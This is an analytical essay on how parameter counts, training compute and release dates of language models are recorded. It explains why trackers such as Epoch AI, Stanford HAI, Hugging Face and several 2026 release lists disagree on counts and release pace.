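# Release frequency and parameter counts of public language models, and what they forecast

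## What a parameter count and a release date record

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. When a developer announces a new one, it is easy to record the date and, if the developer gives it, the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. Research groups have collected both for years and drawn trend lines through them to try to forecast how many models will appear and how good they will be.

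### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a training text of 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

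Most of that computation is multiplication and addition, and the parameters (also called weights) are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model, Apertus 70B, in unusual detail. The model is a stack of 80 layers. Based on the published dimensions, each layer has about 856 million parameters, so the layers contain 68 billion in total. Nearly all the rest of the advertised 70 billion are in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back again.

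A parameter count depends on whether it includes the embeddings, the tables for tokens and their positions. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left them out, whereas the later work on DeepMind's Chinchilla model counted all parameters. For a model as big as Apertus 70B, the choice changes the count by a few per cent. It matters more in small models, where the tables make up a larger share of the parameters.

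Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. One such run produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use, such as an assistant that answers questions or a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps. Developers do this with example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good output.

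Post-training normally changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. Apertus 70B and its assistant version, Apertus 70B Instruct, therefore have the same size but behave quite differently. This matters more for forecasting now than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and post-trained models did about equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Since 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, neither of which is reflected in a parameter count.

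In most of this literature, "capability" means scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 got 86.4% of them right, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 got 70.0%.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula comes close:

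training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues and counts the operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which processes the token, multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running total, making two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more.

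Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These are the figures for Apertus 70B, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues added up the operations layer by layer instead of using the shortcut. They arrived at 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. The number of operations this takes depends partly on the length of the context, so a formula that uses only parameters and tokens misses some of them. For the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the same figure as in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is weaker evidence of the formula's accuracy than it seems.

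Regulators also estimate training compute from parameter and token counts. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. One of their examples, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

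The formula relates compute, parameter count and training tokens, so any two of them give the third. Compute alone does not determine the size, since 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would also train a 700-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. But the public record can hold a usable compute figure even for a model whose parameter count nobody outside the company knows, because compute can be estimated from hardware use. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a widely used database of AI models, describes this method in *Estimation*. It multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and by the fraction of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30–50%. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

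### Dense and mixture-of-experts, open-weight and closed

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Apertus are dense, so their parameter counts indicate both how much each model stores and roughly how much computation it does per token.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its larger blocks with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. It therefore has two parameter counts. Total parameters are all those the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses to process a single token. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Some developers put both figures in the model's name, so a model labelled 235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and about 22 billion active ones.

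For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute formula uses the active parameters. A table in *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active ones and 17 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high. Trinity Large and the largest Llama 3.1 model can both be called "400-billion-parameter models", but by these figures the Llama model took nearly thirty times as much computation to train.

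Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and count them to check its size. A closed model is available only through a product or a paid interface, and its developer decides whether to disclose its size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that draws on Epoch AI's database, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 45 were available through a paid interface, the most common arrangement.

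Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who released their data pipeline and training code along with their model, complain that open-weight developers often reveal very little about their training data beyond the token count. The token count is enough, however, to estimate training compute when the parameter count is also known. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 entries, all of them open-weight or more open than that, against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two entries met the criterion for final training compute, but 37 met the one for data size. Readers can therefore still make a serviceable estimate of compute for most of the other open models.

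### Why forecasters turned to these two numbers

A release date is public almost by definition. For several years, size was nearly as easy to find because developers routinely stated it. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, training tokens and compute for GPT-3 and for Google's and DeepMind's models of the period, down to a test version of LaMDA with 2.1 million parameters. Sizes also rose steeply enough to make extrapolation tempting. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, notes that OpenAI went from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in two years.

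There was also a good scientific reason to care about size. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Loss fell along a smooth curve as models grew. With N for the number of parameters outside the embeddings and N_c for a constant, the fit was

loss = (N_c / N)^0.076

so that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the model hardly mattered by comparison: the ratio of width to depth could vary forty-fold with only a slight effect on performance. If shape hardly matters, one number goes a long way towards describing a model, and a bare parameter count becomes worth recording.

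The result came with a condition that is easy to drop when quoting it. The curve holds when neither the amount of data nor the amount of training is the bottleneck, and Kaplan and colleagues named size, data and compute together as the things performance depends on. Size could stand in for all three while developers trained on similar amounts of text. In the 2022 table GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher each saw roughly 300 billion tokens, and the larger of the two, Gopher, is also the one with more compute. Chinchilla, in the same table, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and slightly more training compute. From then on a size without a token count was a much poorer guide. (Loss is not a benchmark score either, and the step from one to the other needs evidence of its own.)

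### Withheld sizes and uncertain counts

Two difficulties run through the whole subject: the leading developers stopped publishing sizes, and "one release" has no fixed meaning.

Disclosure changed in March 2023, when OpenAI wrote that its report on GPT-4 contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", hardware, or training compute, citing competition and safety. The same report demonstrates that scale predicts performance. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. But the chart of this result sets GPT-4's own compute to 1, so outsiders can see that the curve fits but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

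Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. It suspects that models have grown more than the published counts show. I would put this more strongly, because the missing counts come disproportionately from the largest models. A trend through the published counts therefore describes only the developers who publish them.

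*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a similar decline in transparency across companies, with the average score falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. The two years' scores are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. Estimates fill part of the gap, but they are less precise. Epoch AI labels its entry for GPT-4 "Speculative", which means the 90% interval runs from about 1/31 of the recorded value to 31 times that value.

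Two careful trackers can report yearly release totals that differ several-fold without either making a mistake, because they can count the same releases differently. Llama 3.1 was one announcement in July 2024 but included three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Apertus came out in two sizes, each as a base model and as an assistant, so a tracker could count it as one release, two or four. The developer of a closed model can also replace the model and keep its name, so Erdil has to specify the November 2024 version of GPT-4o when comparing speeds and prices. An entry can also cover a range of dates. Islam and Zaman let an entry be either a single release or a group of variants with shared documentation, and their entry for the original Falcon models spans May to September 2023.

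Forecasters use these records to address three questions. The first is how many models, especially large ones, developers will release. Epoch AI, extrapolating from its database, projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This forecast does not depend on published sizes because its threshold is based on compute. The second question is how capable a model of a given size will be, since models with the same number of parameters can receive very different amounts of training. The third is whether progress is speeding up or developers are just announcing models more often.

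## How release records are compiled and what they count as one model

Whether developers are announcing models more often depends first on which list you use. Baidu, the Chinese search company, put more than 100 releases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). The *Models Table*, which the analyst Alan D. Thompson compiles by hand, lists eight Baidu models for that year, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, lists one. The counts differ because Hugging Face counts uploads, Thompson counts the models he thinks are worth listing, and the AI Index counts only models that pass a test of importance.

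### Who decides what enters

Epoch AI's database covers machine-learning models of every kind since 1950, so its count of AI models includes more than language models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must have reliable documentation, include a learning component and have actually been trained. On 13 June 2026 the database held 3,545 models, of which 1,801 were language models from 2018 or later. The undated field list in Epoch AI's *Records* gives a total of 3,731 models, so it is probably somewhat newer.

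Most forecasts and charts use a subset, the notable models. In the *Records* count there were 1,128 of them, or 30%. A model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- training compute that cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
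- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- the judgement of Epoch's staff that it is at least as notable as the rest.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The cost threshold changes over time, so once the most expensive model has cost $500 million to train, another model must cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost. The published criteria are not quite consistent. Epoch AI's question-and-answer page still has a threshold of 1,000 citations, and it defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release, whereas *Records* defines them as the top five.

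An automated Google search runs each week to find new models, and Epoch's staff add others they find. They aim to enter major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months. When a family comes in several sizes, they prefer the version that used the most compute and add the other versions only if those are independently notable. This raises the typical model size in the database.

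Each entry also gets a confidence grade. "Confident" means that the 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" means a factor of 10, and "Speculative", GPT-4's grade, is the loosest. The grade reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so an entry can be "Speculative" even though its parameter count is exact. If Epoch knows only the month of a release, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. These placeholders don't affect yearly totals, but some of the day counts between releases will be artefacts.

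Thompson (2026) says the Models Table covers more than 800 models, "documented by hand and updated the day each model launches". He publishes no threshold for inclusion, and his choices are not uniform. Llama 3.1 has one row, for the version with 405 billion parameters, while Llama 4 has three. Some rows are for robot-control or protein models. He includes models that no outsider can use and marks them in a separate column. If a developer withholds a model's size, Thompson enters his own estimate in italics, drawing partly on private contacts at the companies. The table therefore has few blanks, but readers cannot check all of it, and copying the numbers as plain text removes the italics that mark his estimates.

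Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, and between January and August 2026 the number of public model repositories there grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Very few of these are new models in the sense a forecaster means. Many are derivatives, such as versions that somebody has trained further on their own data or compressed to run on a laptop. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, growing by 180 to 210 a day. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026), a hand-picked list for Hugging Face, has 15 notable releases in the 29 days from 16 June 2026. At its average rate from January to August, the site gained more than 60,000 public model repositories every 29 days.

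The list behind *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, falls between these extremes. It covers about 1,500 "mainline" models, meaning every prominent open-weight language model since ChatGPT. A model must take in and produce text, which excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The list is public, which is an advantage, but it depends on two people's judgement of which models are prominent. Lambert and Brand track derivatives separately, and count one only if its parent is on the list and it has more than five downloads. They also exclude copies repackaged for local use, but a wave of spam from June 2024 still got through.

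Other trackers follow only a few large developers, which makes the job manageable but doesn't settle what counts as a release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated extract of a public tracker, lists 223 releases from ten developers between 11 June 2018 and 31 July 2026. It leaves out fine-tuned versions, research checkpoints, community uploads and models for images, audio or video. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts only "major" releases, from five developers, between early 2023 and mid-2026. DeepSeek, which released its first model in late 2023, has 21 releases in the first record and five in the second.

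### Four units of counting

Part of that fourfold difference comes from the unit. A tracker can count training runs, named releases, dated versions or uploaded files.

The training run is the natural unit for questions about compute, chips and money, because pre-training a base model has usually been the expensive step. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses this unit to project the number of future large models, so all the assistants and reasoning models that a developer makes from one base model count as one. Epoch cautions that some post-trained variants are significant in their own right and that regulators may count each deployed variant separately.

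Named releases are easier to count because the developer has already named them. *Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart of recent models, separates new models from updates mainly by "how the developers describe and market it". But naming is inconsistent. In October 2024 Anthropic released a substantially better model and kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison recalls that developers started calling it 3.6, and that Anthropic then skipped that number and went to 3.7. A count by name misses the October model, but Thompson listed it in a separate row as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)".

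Counting each distinct model that a developer puts behind its interface, or each dated version, captures such cases, but it also counts a small correction the same as a new generation. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* has separate entries for variants like "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017", and in autumn 2026 it showed 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days. The AI Index lists 19 notable OpenAI models for all of 2025.

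Counting each uploaded file as one model takes the least judgment, but it is also the method most sensitive to how developers package their releases. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 family alone.

### The DeepSeek V3 family under each rule

DeepSeek V3 is a good test of what counts as one model because so many later models derive from it. On 25 December 2024 Willison (2024), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, noted that the base model had appeared on Hugging Face with no announcement or documentation, so the release date depends on whether a record uses the upload or the announcement. DeepSeek also uploaded V3 itself, the assistant made from that base. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model post-trained from V3, and an experimental sibling, R1-Zero. It then updated V3 in March and R1 in May, adding the dates 0324 and 0528 to their names.

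DeepSeek also trained seven much smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output and uploaded them under R1's name. Perplexity released a modified R1 called R1 1776, and Microsoft released one called MAI-DS-R1. The counts up to the end of May 2025, the month of Epoch's projection, are as follows.

| What counts as one model | DeepSeek V3 family, to 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| A new training run (Epoch AI's projection) | 1 |
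| A new name from DeepSeek, ignoring dated updates | 2 |
| A row for a DeepSeek model in Thompson's table | 4 |
| The same, plus rows for other companies' modified versions | 6 |
| A full-size model uploaded by DeepSeek | 6 |
| Any model uploaded by DeepSeek under the V3 or R1 name | 13 |

A release record can also leave a model out entirely. One of the methods in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study of the pace of progress, uses only the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a reasonable way to follow three leading companies over time, but it excludes DeepSeek's R1, one of the most discussed releases of 2025.

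The gap between the rules kept widening after May. By the end of 2025, Thompson's table had eight DeepSeek rows at V3's size, the later ones being V3.1-Base, V3.1-Terminus, Math-V2 and V3.2-Speciale. The training-run rule also became harder to apply, because DeepSeek made V3.1-Base by continuing to pre-train the V3 base. That could count as a new run or a long extension of the old one, depending on the definition, and Epoch's published example doesn't go beyond V3 and R1.

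The reported size also varies. Willison and Thompson give 685 billion parameters for models in this family, while Lambert and Brand give 671 billion. Hugging Face shows 685 billion because the upload includes both the 671-billion-parameter main model and a 14-billion-parameter module for predicting further ahead than the next token.

Epoch applied the one-run rule to its projection, but the AI Index counts models from the notable-models list more loosely. It credits DeepSeek with four notable models in 2025, although all of DeepSeek's large releases that year descended from V3. Partly because of this difference, Epoch's projection has 70 notable base models for 2023, while the AI Index has 119 notable models. Epoch also added models between the two counts, which explains some of the gap. A forecaster who uses the first number as the starting point and the second as the outcome will see growth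 that didn't happen.

### What the notable list leaves out

Epoch's filter for notable models excludes many large ones. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train. About half of them (156) were notable, and about a quarter (84) were notable and also had a specific compute estimate.

The filter does not remove the same share everywhere. A model near the frontier usually qualifies at once, on cost or on benchmark results. In May 2025, 10^23 FLOP was already about three orders of magnitude below the frontier, and an ordinary model at that level had no record to break and cost too little to stand out. As the frontier moves away from any fixed threshold, the models just above it become less likely to be notable. A count of notable models over 10^23 FLOP will therefore miss a growing share of them, and will understate growth. (*Records*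 has 521 models that are "possibly over" this level. The wording is looser than "likely", so the rise from 324 mixes new models with doubtful ones.)

Leaving out models with no known training compute also changes both the level and the slope of the trend. Of the 70 notable base models of 2023, 44 (63%) had a known training compute. Scaling up by a fixed factor would not correct for the missing models, because this share has changed. Since 2010, the number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, and the number with known compute by 18%.

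### Why the latest year looks low

The AI Index, using a snapshot of Epoch's database from 12 February 2026, counts 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025, which the chapter reports in its opening, is weaker evidence of a decline than it appears.

The snapshot was taken six weeks after the end of 2025. A modest model from November had not had time to collect 5,000 citations or a million users, while a model from early 2023 had had three years. Epoch's search can also take some months to find less prominent models. These delays hardly affect large models, which tend to qualify immediately, so the latest year is missing mainly small and cheap models, and its average model size will be higher as a result. No search can remove a further delay, because a model enters a public record only when its developer reveals it, which may be long after training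 ended.

One way around the problem is to compare counts made equally soon after each year ended, using the figure that each edition of the AI Index gave for the previous year. The 2024 edition listed 61 American and 15 Chinese notable models for 2023, and the 2025 edition listed 40 and 15 for 2024, figures that Fudan University still quotes. The 2026 edition lists 50 and 30 for 2025. The combined totals for the three years are 76, 55 and 80. Both methods show a drop in 2024, but this one shows a rise of about 45% in 2025 rather than a second drop.

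The comparison is imperfect, because Epoch may have searched more thoroughly or applied its criteria differently from one year to the next. But the total for 2024 has grown since the first count, when the two countries that produce most notable models had 55 between them. The world total is now 98. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly totals may not match earlier editions, because Epoch keeps adding new and historic models.

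The figures for 2025 have apparently begun to change too. The web version of the same Stanford HAI chapter lists 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones, while the PDF lists 50 and 30. The web version doesn't explain the difference, but a later snapshot of the data would. Its figures for the two countries add up to 94, while the PDF's total for the whole world is 95.

Epoch found the same pattern in its own data. The yearly number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch attributes this mostly to incomplete coverage but doesn't rule out a real decrease. Forecasts depend heavily on how much of the decrease is treated as lag. In its high scenario, Epoch treats all of it as lag and extends the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021, while in its middle scenario it uses 18%.

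### Whose sizes are on record

Parameter counts are also biased, because the sizes that developers withhold are mostly those of the largest models. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), published the month before OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4, describes the beginnings of this. It sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted services, paid interfaces, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman found that large companies were keeping their most powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on openness released theirs. Developers can restrict access to a model and still disclose its size, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, which was available only through an interface.

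When developers withhold some models' sizes, the average published size can fall even as models grow. Suppose that in one year developers release three models, with 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, and publish all three sizes. The average is 370 billion. The next year every model is three times as large, but the developer of the biggest one keeps its size secret. The published sizes are now 30 and 300 billion, so their average falls by more than half, to 165 billion.

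Epoch has a parameter count for 64% of its entries and a training compute figure for 38%. The entries cover all kinds of model over seven decades, including many academic systems whose papers routinely state the size. The 64% is therefore a poor guide to coverage among the largest recent language models, where gaps matter most for a trend in size.

Changes in release policy can also move the average in the other direction. According to Hugging Face, Baidu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, favoured closed models before 2025 and then turned decisively to open releases. Their large models entered the sample of checkable sizes because of a business decision, regardless of any general trend in model size. Developers also sometimes disclose a model's size long after releasing it. In November 2025, nine months after the release of Grok 3, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that Grok 3 and Grok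 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Both would have been missing from a chart of published sizes drawn that summer but could have been included by the end of the year.

Thompson estimates every missing size. This keeps the largest closed models in the sample, but it replaces selection bias with estimation error. When he enters 2 trillion parameters, for example, he puts the real range at roughly 1 to 3 trillion. A forecaster who wants only checkable sizes can instead follow the open-weight models of a fixed group of developers. That sample changes much less from year to year, but it leaves out closed models.

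## How often language models are released

Public lists for 2026 contain from a few dozen to several hundred thousand new models, depending on what they count. Their growth rates vary about as much as their totals.

### Uploads to Hugging Face

The broadest count is the number of public model repositories on Hugging Face, which was 74,970 on 1 October 2022. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, measured growth of 3.16% a week, which doubles the total every 22 weeks. As a check, they looked up the total for 4 March 2023, 22 weeks later, and found 145,306 repositories, slightly less than double.

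Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026, far short of the 50 million it would have passed by then at that pace. Growth had slowed well before October. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered 1.86 million models, and by January 2026 the site had 2.43 million. The total rose by about 31% between January and late October, a rate at which it would double in roughly two years. Even so, about 19,000 new repositories appeared each week in 2026, up from 3,200 a week in the winter of 2022–23.

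Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to Hugging Face, about half of those on the site in March 2026 had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A large share are derivatives. By Alibaba's own count in August, the company had released more than 460 Qwen models, and there were more than 300,000 derivatives, or about 650 for each original (Fortune, 2026). (Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives in March, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.) By contrast, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of open-weight models, had 817 entries from 270 organisations in early September 2026. A rise in uploads therefore mostly reflects more people adapting models and sharing the results.

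### Notable models

Epoch AI's list of notable models grows far more slowly. The number of notable base models has grown 12% a year since 2010, doubling about every six years, and the number with known training compute has grown 18% a year, doubling about every four.

Even these rates may overstate how steadily releases have compounded. Epoch AI found that, for models with known compute, a straight line adding three or four models a year fits the 2010–2024 data slightly better than an exponential. Recent years show no clear growth. Stanford HAI's looser count, from the same database, fell in both 2024 and 2025, though late additions will probably raise the 2025 total.

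### Releases by the large developers

Lists of language models from a few large developers show the steep growth that people usually have in mind. Keenable's extract of the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, for example, contains 223 releases: eight from before 2023, 21 from 2023, 55 from 2024, 84 from 2025 and 55 from the first seven months of 2026. Keenable warns that automatic extraction can introduce errors, so the yearly totals are more reliable than any single row.

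Segreto (2026) used a stricter rule in the newsletter essay *The Release Clock*, counting only flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) and treating versions that a developer launched on the same day as one release. At the other extreme, LLM Gateway, a company that sells access to other developers' models, lists almost every variant separately in its catalogue, *When every LLM was released*.

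| List | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Average gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Gateway | Models of all kinds in one vendor's catalogue | 8 | 49 | 186 | 184 (to 9 October) | 2.0 days |
| Stanford HAI | Notable AI models of all kinds, worldwide | 119 | 98 | 95 | no figure | 3.8 days |
| Keenable | Language models from ten developers | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 (to 31 July) | 4.3 days |
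| Segreto | Flagship launches by seven developers | 8 (from 14 March) | 12 | 24 | 23 (to 16 July) | 14 days |

Most of these gaps are the days in the year divided by the number of releases. Segreto instead averages the intervals between launches, so his figure of 14 days is slightly less than 365 divided by 24.

The rates differ, at one release every 4 days and one every 14, because the lists follow different counting rules. Keenable's list covers three more developers than Segreto's, and the French company Mistral, which Segreto leaves out, accounts for 32 of Keenable's 223 releases. Keenable also includes smaller and cheaper models that aren't flagships. The difference grows further when a list counts models launched on the same day separately. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which count as one launch under Segreto's rule but as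 three models when counted separately.

LLM Gateway's shorter gap has more to do with what the company sells. Three of the nine newest models in its catalogue on 9 October 2026 generated images or video. The catalogue is also clearly incomplete for the early years, since it lists eight models for 2023 while Keenable lists 21 from just ten developers. The apparent 23-fold increase between 2023 and 2025 therefore mainly reflects the catalogue becoming more complete.

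Stanford HAI's gap between releases is close to Keenable's by coincidence. Stanford HAI's list covers notable AI systems of every kind worldwide, and its yearly total fell between 2023 and 2025. Keenable's list covers only ten companies' language models, and its total quadrupled over the same period.

Segreto's list is missing at least one model, Meta's Muse Spark. He writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Willison covered Muse Spark's launch in April 2026. On a list this short, one or two missing models noticeably change the average gap between releases. *Plotting AI model release cadence* has the narrowest list, with 44 releases from five developers up to mid-2026, or about one every 29 days.

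### The pace during 2026

The lists show that releases became much more frequent between 2023 and 2025, but they differ on 2026. Keenable's list has 55 releases in seven months, a pace of about 94 a year. That would be growth of 12% over 2025, down from 162% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Segreto's list has 23 launches by mid-July, a pace of about 43 a year, which would be a rise of nearly 80%.

Mistral may explain some of the difference, because fewer Mistral releases would lower growth in Keenable's list but not in Segreto's. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, an automatically updated tracker, listed one Mistral release in the 90 days to 6 November 2026, compared with 20 from OpenAI. But those 90 days begin after Keenable's list ends, so this evidence is only suggestive.

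The investor Tunguz (2026) also found no upward trend in releases between November 2025 and mid-August 2026. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, he used the model catalogue of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to count about 20 releases a month from major developers, two and a half times Keenable's monthly rate for 2026. He doesn't name the developers he treats as major, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the choice of companies.

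The pace then appears to have picked up. LM Market Cap has an average of 19.5 new models a month for January to June 2026, almost the same as Tunguz's figure, but 41 a month for July to October:

| Month of 2026 | Models listed by LM Market Cap |
|---|---|
| January | 10 |
| February | 20 |
| March | 21 |
| April | 36 |
| May | 13 |
| June | 17 |
| July | 34 |
| August | 36 |
| September | 59 |
| October | 34 |

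These totals are somewhat inflated because LM Market Cap gives separate entries to free versions and to "batch" versions, which process requests in bulk. Of the 37 entries in the 30 days to 6 November, five repeated another model on the list in this way, too few to explain a doubling even if the earlier months had no repeats. Price directories can also list models that don't exist. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), the public log of a search-analytics company's tracker, records that two directories had pages for "GPT-5.6 Terra Pro", with a price and release date, although OpenAI's documentation had no such model.

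DemandSphere's log provides a check on the September peak. It shows 12 separate launches by Segreto's seven developers that month, counting each developer's same-day releases once, or one launch every two and a half days. Segreto's average for the first half of the year was one every eight days. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the September count includes some cheaper models that Segreto might not call flagships. September was also unusually busy, and LM Market Cap's total fell back to 34 in October.

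The exact release dates are less precise than they appear. DemandSphere dates Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 30 September, when Google first opened it to a vetted group of cybersecurity users, while LM Market Cap dates it to 13 October. The 13-day difference hardly affects a yearly total, but it is longer than most of the gaps between releases on these lists.

### How to read a pooled gap

Figures like "a new model every four days" pool the releases of several developers. Suppose k developers each release a model every g days. Each of them makes 1/g releases a day, so together they make k/g a day, and the average time between releases is

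pooled gap = g / k

If five developers each release a model every 60 days, the average gap between releases across all of them is 12 days. If five more developers join at the same pace, the gap falls to 6 days, even though no developer is releasing models any faster.

Real developers don't all move at the same pace. In that case the rates add up, and the pooled gap G follows from the individual gaps g₁, g₂ and so on:

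1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …

Segreto gives an average gap between flagship releases of 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Together, the two therefore released a flagship about every 16 days. Including another developer, however slow, can only shorten the combined gap. Segreto notes that his gaps shrink further if he includes Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Splitting a product into several versions has the same effect. If every developer replaces its single model with three versions and a list counts all three, the pooled gap falls to a third even though the number of launches stays the same. Comparing the gaps from two lists therefore requires knowing how many developers each list covers and whether it counts launches or models.

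The average gap between releases is also a poor predictor of the wait for the next model, because releases come in bunches. DemandSphere lists five models for 22 September 2026 and none for the next five days. Developers may well cause some of this bunching by timing their launches around one another.

### Where the growth comes from

The total number of releases across developers can rise because more developers take part, each sells more versions of its models, they update existing base models more often, or they carry out more new training runs. These causes have very different implications for forecasting, because training a model from scratch can require a very large computing cluster, while adding a second safeguard setting to an existing model may require almost no training.

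More companies are competing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six developers had a model scoring above 50 on the firm's index of benchmark results in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. Among open-weight developers, Hugging Face reports that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to at least 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or nine-fold in 2025.

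Trackers can exaggerate this by adding companies late. DemandSphere listed 42 models from 14 providers in April 2026 and 121 models from 23 providers by 8 October. It added the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi in September. Yet Lambert and Brand found that in January, Xiaomi's models already handled 27% of the open-model traffic they tracked on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

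Segreto calls the falling pooled gap "largely a composition effect", meaning that it comes from more developers starting to release models. His numbers only partly support this. Between 2024 and 2025, the average gap fell from 103 to 52 days at OpenAI and from 116 to 55 at Anthropic. Those gaps imply that the two companies made about 7 of the 12 launches in 2024 and 14 of the 24 in 2025. Their combined share stayed at a little over half while the total doubled, so they contributed more than half of the increase. The number of developers explains why the pooled gap is so much shorter than any single developer's gap, but for these seven companies it explains much less of the change from 2024 to 2025.

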